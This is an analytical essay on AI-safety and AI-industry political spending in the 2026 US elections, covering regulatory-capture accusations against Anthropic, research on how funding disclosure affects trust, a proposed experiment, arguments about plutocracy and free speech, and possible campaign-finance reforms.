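Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Suppose a new law costs every AI developer $10 million a year in testing and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in sales would hardly notice the expense, but a start-up with $5 million in sales would have to close, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor.

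In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action four months later, so the gift can't have caused the accusation, though it gave people who already believed it another reason to.

Anthropic answers that the rules it supports exempt smaller developers, so the start-up in the example would pay nothing. This weakens the charge but does not fully answer it, because a large company can also benefit from helping to write the technical standards that it and its closest competitors must meet.

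Experiments suggest people discount claims when they know who paid for them. Kesselheim and colleagues, in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They varied the quality of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health or nobody as the funder. The odds that a doctor would be more willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had paid as when the government had. The doctors discounted good trials as well as bad ones. If people treat warnings about AI the same way, they will discount the well-founded ones too.

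An older experiment suggests that Anthropic might have had an advantage in arguing for AI regulation. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams gave readers statements about the criminal justice system, some of them attributed to a convict. The convict persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was persuasive when he argued for stronger ones, because he seemed to have nothing to gain. An AI company that asks for regulation of AI is in a somewhat similar position. The charge of regulatory capture removes this advantage by suggesting that the company does have something to gain, and a $40 million gift to a political group can make that easier to believe.

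Distrust of the companies doesn't always weaken the warning. In his victory speech in November, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia complained that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their own products could cause human extinction, according to NDTV Profit. His attack on the people giving the warnings makes little sense unless the danger is at least partly real. A voter who thinks Anthropic is greedy may want stricter rules for that reason.

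Suspicion of commercial motives also hurts the people who argue against regulation. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser on it (Sacks) was "a representative of Big Tech". A Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' claims about AI safety were "bullshit" had invested in an AI company.

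### Whether AI safety is becoming a Democratic cause

Most of the prominent candidates who have made AI safety a priority are Democrats, including Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Public First wants allies in both parties, but about 70 per cent of the money it has given to its network's two partisan super PACs went to the Democratic one. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) cites filings showing that Public First Action gave $15.4 million to the Democratic super PAC and $7.9 million to the Republican one. Its bipartisan committee transferred another $4 million to the Democratic super PAC and $300,000 to the Republican one.

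Much of the imbalance comes from spending on the Bores campaign. A New York Times analysis cited in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* found that the two networks' four main super PACs had spent $28 million supporting 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting 30 Republicans. If the Democratic figure includes the roughly $13 million that Public First spent on Bores, the super PACs spent about $15 million on the other 20 Democrats, less than they spent on the Republicans.

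A political endorsement can damage trust among supporters of the other side. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. In an experiment the following year, Floyd Zhang told some of the 4,260 American participants about the endorsement and the rest about a change in the journal's design. In *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19* (2023), he reported that Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, were less likely to request its articles about vaccines, and trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

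Arguing for a policy seems to risk less of a scientist's credibility than supporting a candidate. Kotcher and colleagues, in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements by an invented climate scientist. Some only described research, and others called for government action. He lost credibility only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants. Together the two experiments suggest that an AI researcher can call for safety tests with little loss of credibility, but may lose Republican listeners if they learn that he gave $7,000 to a Democrat.

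There is little sign so far that ordinary Republicans have stopped worrying about AI. In 2021, Pew found that 45 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 31 per cent of Democrats. By 2025 the two parties' figures were nearly identical, as Gold noted in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). The parties had therefore converged before either AI network spent anything on a candidate, and the figures don't cover the period since.

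Republican leaders turned against the cause in September 2026. Trump called fears about AI a hoax and compared them to "Russiagate", his name for the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Sacks described groups linked to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern.

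Campaign money does not seem to have set off these attacks. Scribner reports that they followed calls from AI industry leaders for slower development. Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety, and that the White House thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats from the Biden years. Amodei's $1 million gift in the spring, most of which ended up with the Democratic super PAC, probably strengthened that impression, but Anthropic would have had the same staff and chief executive without any donations.

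Anthropic's leaders have responded by distancing themselves from effective altruism. Dario Amodei insists that he is not a member, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, says she doesn't "identify with that terminology". Yet Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was once Dario's roommate. The memo's author called such ties "the Anthropic knot". Anthropic risks looking evasive when it plays down connections that are so easy to find, though these connections do not make the Amodeis wrong about AI.

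### Advertisements about something else

Both networks mostly campaign without mentioning AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found advertisements from the same funder that took opposite sides on Trump. Leading the Future's money paid for an advertisement saying that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, "fought back against MAGA", and for the "MAGA warrior" advertisement supporting Chris Gober in Texas. Public First's affiliates also tailored their message about Trump to their audience, supporting the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred in Texas. None of these advertisements mentioned AI.

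The same was true of the advertising reporters saw earlier in the year. In the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), an advertisement for Celeste Maloy, whom Public First supported, quotes Trump's promise that she "will never let you down". Another praises Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat supported by Leading the Future, for "standing up to big pharma". Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026) noted that committee names such as Defending Our Values PAC also hide the groups' connection to the industry.

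Leading the Future took this approach deliberately, following the crypto industry's example. Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, defended it to the Los Angeles Times, saying the group wanted to help its candidates win instead of constantly promoting its own issue. That reasonably describes what most interest groups do.

The practice is more awkward for Public First, which told Axios in *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) that it wanted to make AI policy a standard campaign topic. Many of its advertisements gave voters no reason to think about AI. A member of Congress who wins on her loyalty to Trump can't tell her colleagues that voters elected her to regulate AI. A voter who sees both the pro-Trump and the anti-Trump advertisements may reasonably conclude that the people paying for them will say whatever wins votes.

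In the short run, leaving AI out of campaign advertisements may protect the credibility of the warnings. A voter who sees Hoyle standing up to drug companies has no reason to think of AI safety, so she can't hold the advertisement against it. The risk is that she later learns that donors concerned about AI paid for it. Ridout, Franz and Fowler found in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015) that attack advertisements from unknown groups worked better than those from candidates, but that telling people who had funded the groups removed the advantage. The study measured opinions of candidates, not trust in the donors' cause, but the result suggests that an obscure committee name helps partly because voters would react badly to learning who the donors are.

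### What spending might add to a warning

Spending can also make a warning more believable, because donating one's own money suggests sincerity. But a donation is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would be unlikely to make it. A company that expected to profit from regulation might give $20 million to a group that promotes it, whether or not the company's leaders feared a catastrophe. A researcher who gives $7,000 gets no business benefit and may hurt his chances of a government job.

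Suppose a sceptic thinks a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If half of sincere companies and 40 per cent of insincere ones would make a large political gift, the gift raises the chance that the company is sincere only from 50 to 56 per cent. If 10 per cent of sincere researchers but only 1 per cent of insincere ones would give $7,000, a researcher's gift raises the chance to 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, but hard-money donors' gifts are better evidence of sincerity than gifts from the companies they work for. A gift from someone with no stake in an AI company would be stronger evidence still, since many of the Anthropic and OpenAI employees who gave may own shares in their employers.

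Supporters of the spending also argue that staying silent would let their opponents go unchallenged. This argument is stronger for Congress than for public debate. Legislators might have faced threats from Leading the Future's network with nobody to defend them, but the network's advertisements seldom argued about AI and so left little to answer. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted AI laws. If he is right, the safety side's lobbying helped to create the opponent that its campaign money then had to fight. But a movement that wants laws has to ask for them, and somebody in the industry would surely have resisted eventually.

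The most common defence of the spending is that the public grew more worried about AI while it was happening. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 per cent of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and in the November exit poll two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. If campaign money had made the warnings unbelievable, one might have expected concern to fall.

This doesn't show that the spending was harmless, because concern might have risen more without it, and polls can't measure that difference. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because NBC worded its two questions differently and asked the second only of people who had voted. Other things also made people worry in 2026, including data centres, electricity bills and a series of computer attacks involving AI. The largest increase that Pew measured came between December 2022 and August 2023, when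 AI safety donors were spending very little on elections. Pew's figure for 2025 was slightly lower than its figure for 2023.

General worry about AI is also a poor measure of trust in the people who warn of catastrophe. In a poll for the public relations firm Edelman in November 2025, only 17 per cent of Americans wanted more use of AI in everyday life. Many of the rest may have been thinking of jobs, fake videos or their children's homework. Someone with those concerns could still believe that Anthropic is exaggerating the risk of extinction to sell its products.

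### What the other side's spending cost it

Leading the Future has faced a more visible backlash than Public First. At a tense meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with the super PAC. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of its main donors, and Lehane had advised on setting it up. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes the meeting and what followed.

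On 1 June OpenAI announced that no outside political group spoke for it. Shantanu Jain, a researcher there, welcomed the statement because staff could now show it to congressional aides. His remark is some of the best evidence that a super PAC can damage its donors' standing with legislators, since he evidently thought OpenAI needed to reassure them. But Nathan Leamer, who runs the non-profit that Leading the Future funds, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money.

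According to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), the pressure grew after the Bores race and led Brockman to cancel his second $25 million donation. At the end of September he told staff that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, claimed some of the credit, saying that progressives had worked to make the group "as toxic as AIPAC".

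Ron Conway withdrew two weeks later. He started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats, which suggests that he had come to see the super PAC as an obstacle to better relations. By then Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

Some politicians were uneasy about receiving Leading the Future's help. When the super PAC endorsed Hoyle, an Oregon congresswoman, she first replied that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people", and her spokesman stressed that she had not sought the endorsement. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* reports that she issued a series of friendlier statements after reporters contacted the super PAC. The group's affiliate had spent more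 than $290,000 on advertisements for her.

No donor of similar importance is known to have left Public First, partly because its supporters agree with the people around them. Brockman gave to a cause that many of his employees opposed, whereas Anthropic's staff gave to the same side as their chief executive. The withdrawals are therefore better evidence of opinion inside OpenAI and among Democrats than of which network the public trusts less.

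AI safety donors also depend more on public trust than Leading the Future does. Leading the Future can succeed without persuading anyone that AI is safe, as long as enough legislators leave the industry alone, while AI safety donors need people to act on a prediction. Even if they kept all their funders, a small fall in trust could hurt them more than losing Brockman and Conway hurt Leading the Future.

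### How a study could measure the effect

No published study appears to have tested whether political donations make people less likely to believe warnings about AI. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on doctors, scientists and attack advertisements, each of which differs from the case of AI in an important way.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would show the same warning, from the same AI scientist, to five randomly chosen groups of Americans. The first group would learn nothing about donations. The second would read that the scientist had given $7,000 to a research charity, the third that he had given it to a Democratic candidate, and the fourth that he had divided it between a Democrat and a Republican. The fifth would read that his employer had given $20 million to a political group. Everyone would then estimate the chance of an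 AI catastrophe and say whether they supported mandatory safety tests, and would answer the same questions again a month later.

Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of politics from that of generosity. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether giving to both parties helps, and the fifth group would test the suspicion of commercial interest.

The study would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point fall in support for safety tests, from a starting point of about 50 per cent, each group needs roughly 1,600 people:

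16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 1,600

That makes 8,000 people in all. Finding out whether the effect on Republicans was five points larger than the effect on Democrats would take about four times as many.

The researchers would also need a separate survey of how many people know about the donations, because everyone in an experiment learns of them. If learning of a gift lowers belief by five points but only one voter in ten hears of it, the average drop across all voters is half a point. Congressional aides are much more likely to know who gives to whom, so the average drop among them could be larger. It would be harder to measure, though, because Congress has only 535 members. An experiment that divided their offices into two groups could reliably detect only a drop of about 12 points or more.

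## Counterweight or plutocracy: the argument about billionaire-funded safety politics

Even if campaign money produced good laws without damaging AI safety's credibility, people could still object that a few rich donors should not have so much say over who sits in Congress. Supporters of the spending reply that the AI industry was already using its money to influence elections, and that money on the other side gives some of the power back to voters.

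### The counterweight argument

Jacob Eliosoff, the fund manager who began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising, told Curi that he steps in when politicians feel they can't speak because of "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity that's going to go after them". Other donors told her they cared less about party or specific policies than about industry money silencing candidates. *Consider Supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the EA Forum, claimed that the industry was attacking Bores to show everyone that supporting AI regulation was "political suicide".

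According to the counterweight argument, the threat of attack from a network with $50 million can make a legislator avoid AI, even if the attack never comes. Her voters want AI regulated. Money that removes the threat lets her do what they want, so elections follow public opinion more closely than they would without it.

The claim about voters has good support. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes figures from the pollster David Shor in the autumn of 2026 showing that 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after hearing about the risk from China. However, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance.

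That low ranking makes the threat more effective, but it also means voters choose between candidates mainly for other reasons. Suppose 51 per cent of the voters in Valerie Foushee's primary preferred her rival on taxes and health care, and both candidates would have supported the same AI rules. If Public First's $1.6 million won the race for Foushee, the result would have reflected voters' wishes less well on taxes and health care, with no improvement on AI. Nobody knows whether the race was like this, but the counterweight argument doesn't account for the possibility.

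The counterweight argument also applies to less of the spending than its supporters imply. Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed by June, and his race accounted for nearly a quarter of the money Public First says it spent. Some of the rest offset the industry's support for a rival, such as Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. But helping a friendly incumbent whom the industry has not attacked is ordinary interest-group politics, and so is Guardrails Alliance's campaign against Jimmy Gomez.

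By one count, the spending meant to counterbalance the AI industry's exceeded it. Gage puts reported election spending by super PACs on the industry's side at $27.9 million, compared with $44.4 million for safety groups and their populist allies. NDTV Profit's totals show a much smaller gap, $54 million to $63 million. Neither comparison includes the industry's lobbying or Andreessen and Horowitz's other political gifts. Safety donors can reasonably argue that those should count too, but if every kind of industry influence counts, it is hard to say how much safety spending would be enough to balance it.

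Leading the Future's donors can also describe their money as a counterweight. According to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), they say they are trying to stop the United States from losing the AI race to China. An investor who believes that frightened voters and well-funded safety groups are pushing Congress into a historic mistake has the same kind of reason to spend as Eliosoff, though Eliosoff has the advantage that most voters agree with him.

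### The plutocracy argument

The philosopher John Rawls held that a just society must guarantee the "fair value" of political liberties, meaning that people with similar abilities and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and winning office, however much money they have. Giving everyone the same legal right to buy political advertisements does not meet this standard, because a billionaire can afford far more of them than a cleaner can.

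Rawls did not extend the same guarantee to other freedoms, such as religion, partly because room in politics is limited. A super PAC that fills the last two weeks of a primary with advertisements leaves less attention for everyone else, whereas a rich congregation's grand church does not stop a poor congregation from praying. *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020) argues that Rawls never set out his reasoning clearly. The philosopher Thomas Christiano reaches a similar conclusion to Rawls more directly, arguing that citizens should have equal resources for influencing decisions about the society they share.

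Both networks fail these tests. Few Americans can afford to give one House candidate the maximum allowed in an election cycle. Dario Amodei's $1 million is 143 times that maximum, and the Brockmans' $25 million is more than 3,500 times as much.

Some philosophers who value political equality think strict equality is too demanding, and accept unequal influence if it leads to better decisions. AI safety donors could use this defence, since many of them have studied a danger that most voters have not. But Marc Andreessen, a donor on the other side, also thinks he understands AI better than most voters do. Deciding whose influence improves decisions requires knowing who is right about AI, which is what the two sides dispute.

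Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, makes a related criticism of philanthropy in *Just Giving* (2018). He argues that a very large gift is an exercise of private power over public matters, so the public should scrutinise it rather than just be grateful. Voters can't remove a donor the way they can remove a senator. Reich does see a role for foundations in slow or risky experiments that companies and governments avoid. This is a good defence of funding research on pandemics or AI, but not of election advertising, which tests no new idea.

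Some effective altruists made similar objections in 2022. After Carrick Flynn's defeat, one EA Forum member wrote that billionaires should not buy political power even when they share the movement's aims, and that donors should have considered what Andrea Salinas would do with the seat. Another replied that Salinas's views hardly mattered to someone focused on the long-term future, because improving it is so hard that politicians rarely do so by accident. That answer is consistent, but it implies that people in Oregon should choose their representative for the sake of a cause few of them had heard of.

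Another critic argued that effective altruists should not seek direct political power, mostly for practical reasons. New members of Congress achieve little; only 14 of the 101 in one recent Congress were the main sponsor of a bill that passed. Only about 3 per cent of effective altruists were on the right, so a political movement would become a faction of the Democratic Party. Its candidates' opponents would also have a reason to attack effective altruism itself. The critic recommended persuading officials already in office, but said they did not object to supporting other people's campaigns, so the argument is weaker against Public First than against Flynn.

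### Whether public support excuses the donors' influence

The best-known evidence that rich Americans get their way in politics is a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 policy questions that pollsters had asked between 1981 and 2002 and compared what people wanted with what the government then did. The average citizen's views had almost no independent effect on policy once they accounted for interest groups and the views of people near the 90th percentile of income. Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because the better-off often wanted it too.

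Other political scientists dispute how much this proves. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in 2017 that the rich and the middle class disagreed on only 185 of the questions, and that the rich got their way on 53 per cent of those, a small advantage. People at the 90th percentile are also comfortable professionals rather than billionaires, so the original study is weak evidence about donors like Andreessen or Amodei.

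Donors cannot fully defend their spending by pointing out that most voters agree with them. If voters get the AI rules they want partly because some rich donors want the same rules, the voters still don't have much power over the result, and they could lose the next time they and the donors disagree.

Many of the donors would probably keep spending if voters disagreed with them. Sam Bankman-Fried's network spent millions on pandemic prevention, though hardly any voters chose a candidate on that issue. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone has more reason to spend if the public is complacent, because nobody else will press Congress to act. Eliosoff's objection to silencing candidates would also apply regardless of public opinion. Public support is therefore not why these donors spend, though it may be a reason for other people to object less to the spending.

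The donors also decide which popular causes get millions of dollars, and many policies that most people support have no super PAC. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran as important to their vote than cited AI.

Large political donations are unpopular. *Power & Opportunity* (2016), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, cites a survey in which 96 per cent of Americans called money's influence in politics a serious problem that needed solving. Gallagher (2026), in *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire*, writes that voters now rank it as the country's biggest problem, though the ranking depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Donors who cite public support for AI rules are inconsistent if they ignore public opinion about large donations.

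### People without a vote, and companies with rivals

Longtermists also reply that if AI could end humanity, most of the people with something to lose have not been born yet and can't vote. Even an election that perfectly reflected the wishes of today's voters would not represent these future people, so on this view perhaps someone should spend money on their behalf.

This argument gives today's voters and legislators good reason to consider future people, but it is a weak case for letting rich donors represent them. Nobody chose the donors for that role, and future people can't dismiss them. Leading the Future could also claim to speak for later generations, by arguing that strict rules would delay cures and wealth they would enjoy. Governments can represent future people without relying on donors, as Wales has done through a public commissioner for future generations since 2016. Public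 First hardly needs the argument, because the catastrophe it fears would also kill people who can vote now.

Anthropic could profit from the rules its money supports, because they would bind its rivals too. Suppose careful testing costs each AI company $100 million a year. A company that tests while its rivals don't will fall behind them, but a law that makes them all test removes the disadvantage. Such a law could make everyone safer and also benefit Anthropic, so the company's commercial interest doesn't show that the law is bad. Support for a rule that cost Anthropic more than its rivals would be better evidence of public spirit, though.

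According to the plutocracy argument, Anthropic's motive hardly matters because a company has no vote, but $40 million for polling and public education gives it a say in the debate that few citizens could match.

### The free-speech case

The Supreme Court's 1976 *Buckley* decision contains the main argument against restricting any of these donors. Congress had barred people from independently spending more than $1,000 a year to support or oppose a particular candidate. The Court pointed out that this would make it a crime to buy a quarter-page advertisement for or against a candidate in a major newspaper, although the newspaper's owner could print whatever he liked about the same candidate.

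Defenders of the law had argued that Congress could limit spending to give citizens more equal influence. The Court answered that restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". The legal website Election Judgments calls this perhaps the most important sentence in the Court's campaign finance law.

Law & Liberty's *The Case for More Money in Politics* asks whether a democracy should regulate how people form their opinions or let them do so freely. If it should let them, a researcher who fears AI and pays to warn the public is using free speech for its intended purpose, and so is an investor who pays to reassure the public. This argument also protects people who campaign for a cause before it becomes popular, as AI safety donors did.

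The argument fits the actual advertisements less well. A message praising a candidate's loyalty to Trump, paid for by people whose real concern is AI, does little to help voters form an opinion about AI, even though courts protect it. They have good reason to, since officials who could punish misleading political advertising could also punish their critics.

Rawls thought *Buckley* was a serious mistake. He compared spending limits to rules of order, which let everyone speak without favouring anyone's opinions. He would have allowed limits if they were neutral between political views, affected different groups fairly and were a sensible way to protect equal influence. The legal scholar Richard Hasen takes a similar position in a book discussed in New Rambler Review's *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform*. He thinks political equality can justify limits that do not suppress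 too much speech or competition.

Freiman warns in *Equal Political Liberties* that remedies for unequal influence may make it worse. One danger is that sitting legislators would set the limits on political money. Low limits suit them because voters already know them, while challengers need money to become known.

Abu El-Haj, in *The Political Value of Cash*, describes earlier Supreme Court rulings that treated undue influence and privileged access as forms of corruption, before *Citizens United* returned to the narrow idea of a bought favour. New America's *Political Opportunity* (2015) argues that even a broad idea of corruption can't cover all the ways economic inequality distorts democracy. Under current law, though, corruption is the only ground for limiting this spending, so for now the plutocracy argument is about how donors ought to behave and gives Congress no legal basis for restricting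 them.

### Elon Musk's $445 million

Both AI networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the 2026 election, according to NDTV Profit. That is about seven times what Public First says it spent and nearly four times the total for both networks. Fairshake spent $166 million. Public First accounted for less than 9 per cent of the combined spending by Musk, Fairshake and the two AI networks.

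The comparison shows that political equality would gain little if only AI safety donors held back, though it doesn't make Public First's spending fair. Musk's money also didn't buy him control of Congress, assuming he mostly supported Republicans, as he did in 2024.

However, a dollar from a single-issue group may affect policy more than a dollar from a party donor. *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* argues that party money has little distorting effect because parties want their candidates to take whatever positions win votes, whereas a single-issue group pushes candidates towards one policy. But Musk is an unusual party donor because he owns an AI company and other companies that depend on government contracts and regulators.

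AI safety donors may also become much richer. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of the leading AI companies to make fortunes when their companies go public, and thinks many might spend the money on politics. If 1,000 of them gave $1 million each, they would spend more than twice as much as Musk did, a sum that would be hard to call a counterweight.

### Why neither network wants to stop first

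Suppose each network can spend $50 million or nothing. If only one spends, it gains influence it values at $80 million, and the other suffers a loss it values at the same amount. If both spend, their efforts cancel out and each loses $50 million. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, with Leading the Future's result listed first.

| | Public First holds back | Public First spends |
|---|---|---|
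| **Leading the Future holds back** | 0, 0 | −80, +30 |
| **Leading the Future spends** | +30, −80 | −50, −50 |

Leading the Future does better by spending whether Public First holds back (+30 instead of 0) or spends (−50 instead of −80). Public First faces the same choice, so both spend and end up at −50, although both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever the influence a network could gain by spending alone is worth more to it than the money it would spend. If that influence were worth only $40 million, neither network would spend.

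Donors' behaviour in 2026 fits this model fairly well. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to Public First's super PACs, told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending and that Leading the Future had motivated him "in particular". Public First's organisers also credited their summer fundraising to the backlash against their rivals. Hashim and Irwin noted that Leading the Future then reported no donations for the third quarter, but its opponents kept raising money, and Guardrails Alliance's super PAC raised most of its funds after June.

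The model assumes that equal spending cancels out, but each side has a reason to doubt this. AI safety donors may think a truce would favour the industry, which would keep its lobbyists and its access to the White House. Leading the Future may think a truce would favour its opponents, who have public opinion on their side. Either network might therefore refuse a truce that looks good for both in the table.

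### Ways out

The government could match small donations so that candidates need rich supporters less. New York City pays eight dollars for every dollar of a small donation in its local elections, but congressional elections have no such scheme. A bill the House passed in 2021 would have paid six to one on donations of up to $200, turning $200 into $1,400. Bores would have needed about 13,600 donors of $200 to equal the $19 million that outside groups spent supporting him, and the public would have paid roughly $16 million of it. Matching also wouldn't stop super PACs from spending, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that a state can't give a candidate extra public money because the other side has spent more.

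Voluntary disclosure would be much easier, since neither network would need the other's consent. Both networks' super PACs already name their donors, but their non-profits do not. The named donors to Public First's super PACs include Cohen and Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Public First Action, a non-profit that passes money to its super PACs, declines to discuss its donors, even though its website lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Cohen told Transformer that this use of a non-profit "seems pretty standard", and he is right, but most groups that do it are not asking others to be more open.

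Donors have a serious case for privacy. In his partial dissent in *Buckley*, Chief Justice Warren Burger compared the privacy of political convictions to the secret ballot. This argument is strong for a junior researcher who might lose a government job over a $500 donation, but much weaker for somebody who gives $1 million to influence who sits in Congress. Public First Action could balance privacy with disclosure by naming only people who give more than, say, $100,000 towards election spending. Voters could then take those donors into account, though influence would be no more equal.

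A mutual limit on outside spending would address the arms race directly. In the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that if an outside group advertised to help one of them, that candidate would give half the ad's cost to a charity of the other's choice. Most outside groups stayed off the air. Under the same deal in Manhattan, Leading the Future's $8 million attack on Bores would have cost Micah Lasher $4 million, more than he had raised by early June. But Lasher was the favourite and had Michael Bloomberg's support, so he had little reason to sign.

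The two networks could instead make a pact with each other, though neither is known to have proposed one. Each would need to check that the other was keeping to it, which is difficult while non-profits can pass on money from unnamed donors. The pact also wouldn't bind Meta, Musk or a donor who starts a new super PAC.

Donors could also spend money on changing campaign finance rules. The law professor Lawrence Lessig tried this in 2014 with Mayday PAC, a super PAC that supported candidates who wanted to reduce the power of super PACs. It raised about $10 million and lost most of its races. Guardrails Alliance is in a similarly awkward position because it is a super PAC that campaigns against billionaires buying elections. Public First accuses its opponents of trying to buy the election, but its policy aims concern AI rather than campaign finance.

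Ballot measures look more promising. In 2024 about three-quarters of voters in Maine approved a $5,000 limit on gifts to super PACs in state elections, and a federal judge blocked it the next year. The Supreme Court has never reviewed *SpeechNow.org*, the 2010 appeals court ruling that freed these committees from such limits. Funding a legal challenge to that ruling would cost far less than the AI networks spent in 2026. The current Court would probably reject the challenge, and donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years may not want to wait for a different Court. But if the challenge succeeded and Congress then set a limit, the limit would apply to Musk and Fairshake as well as to both AI networks.
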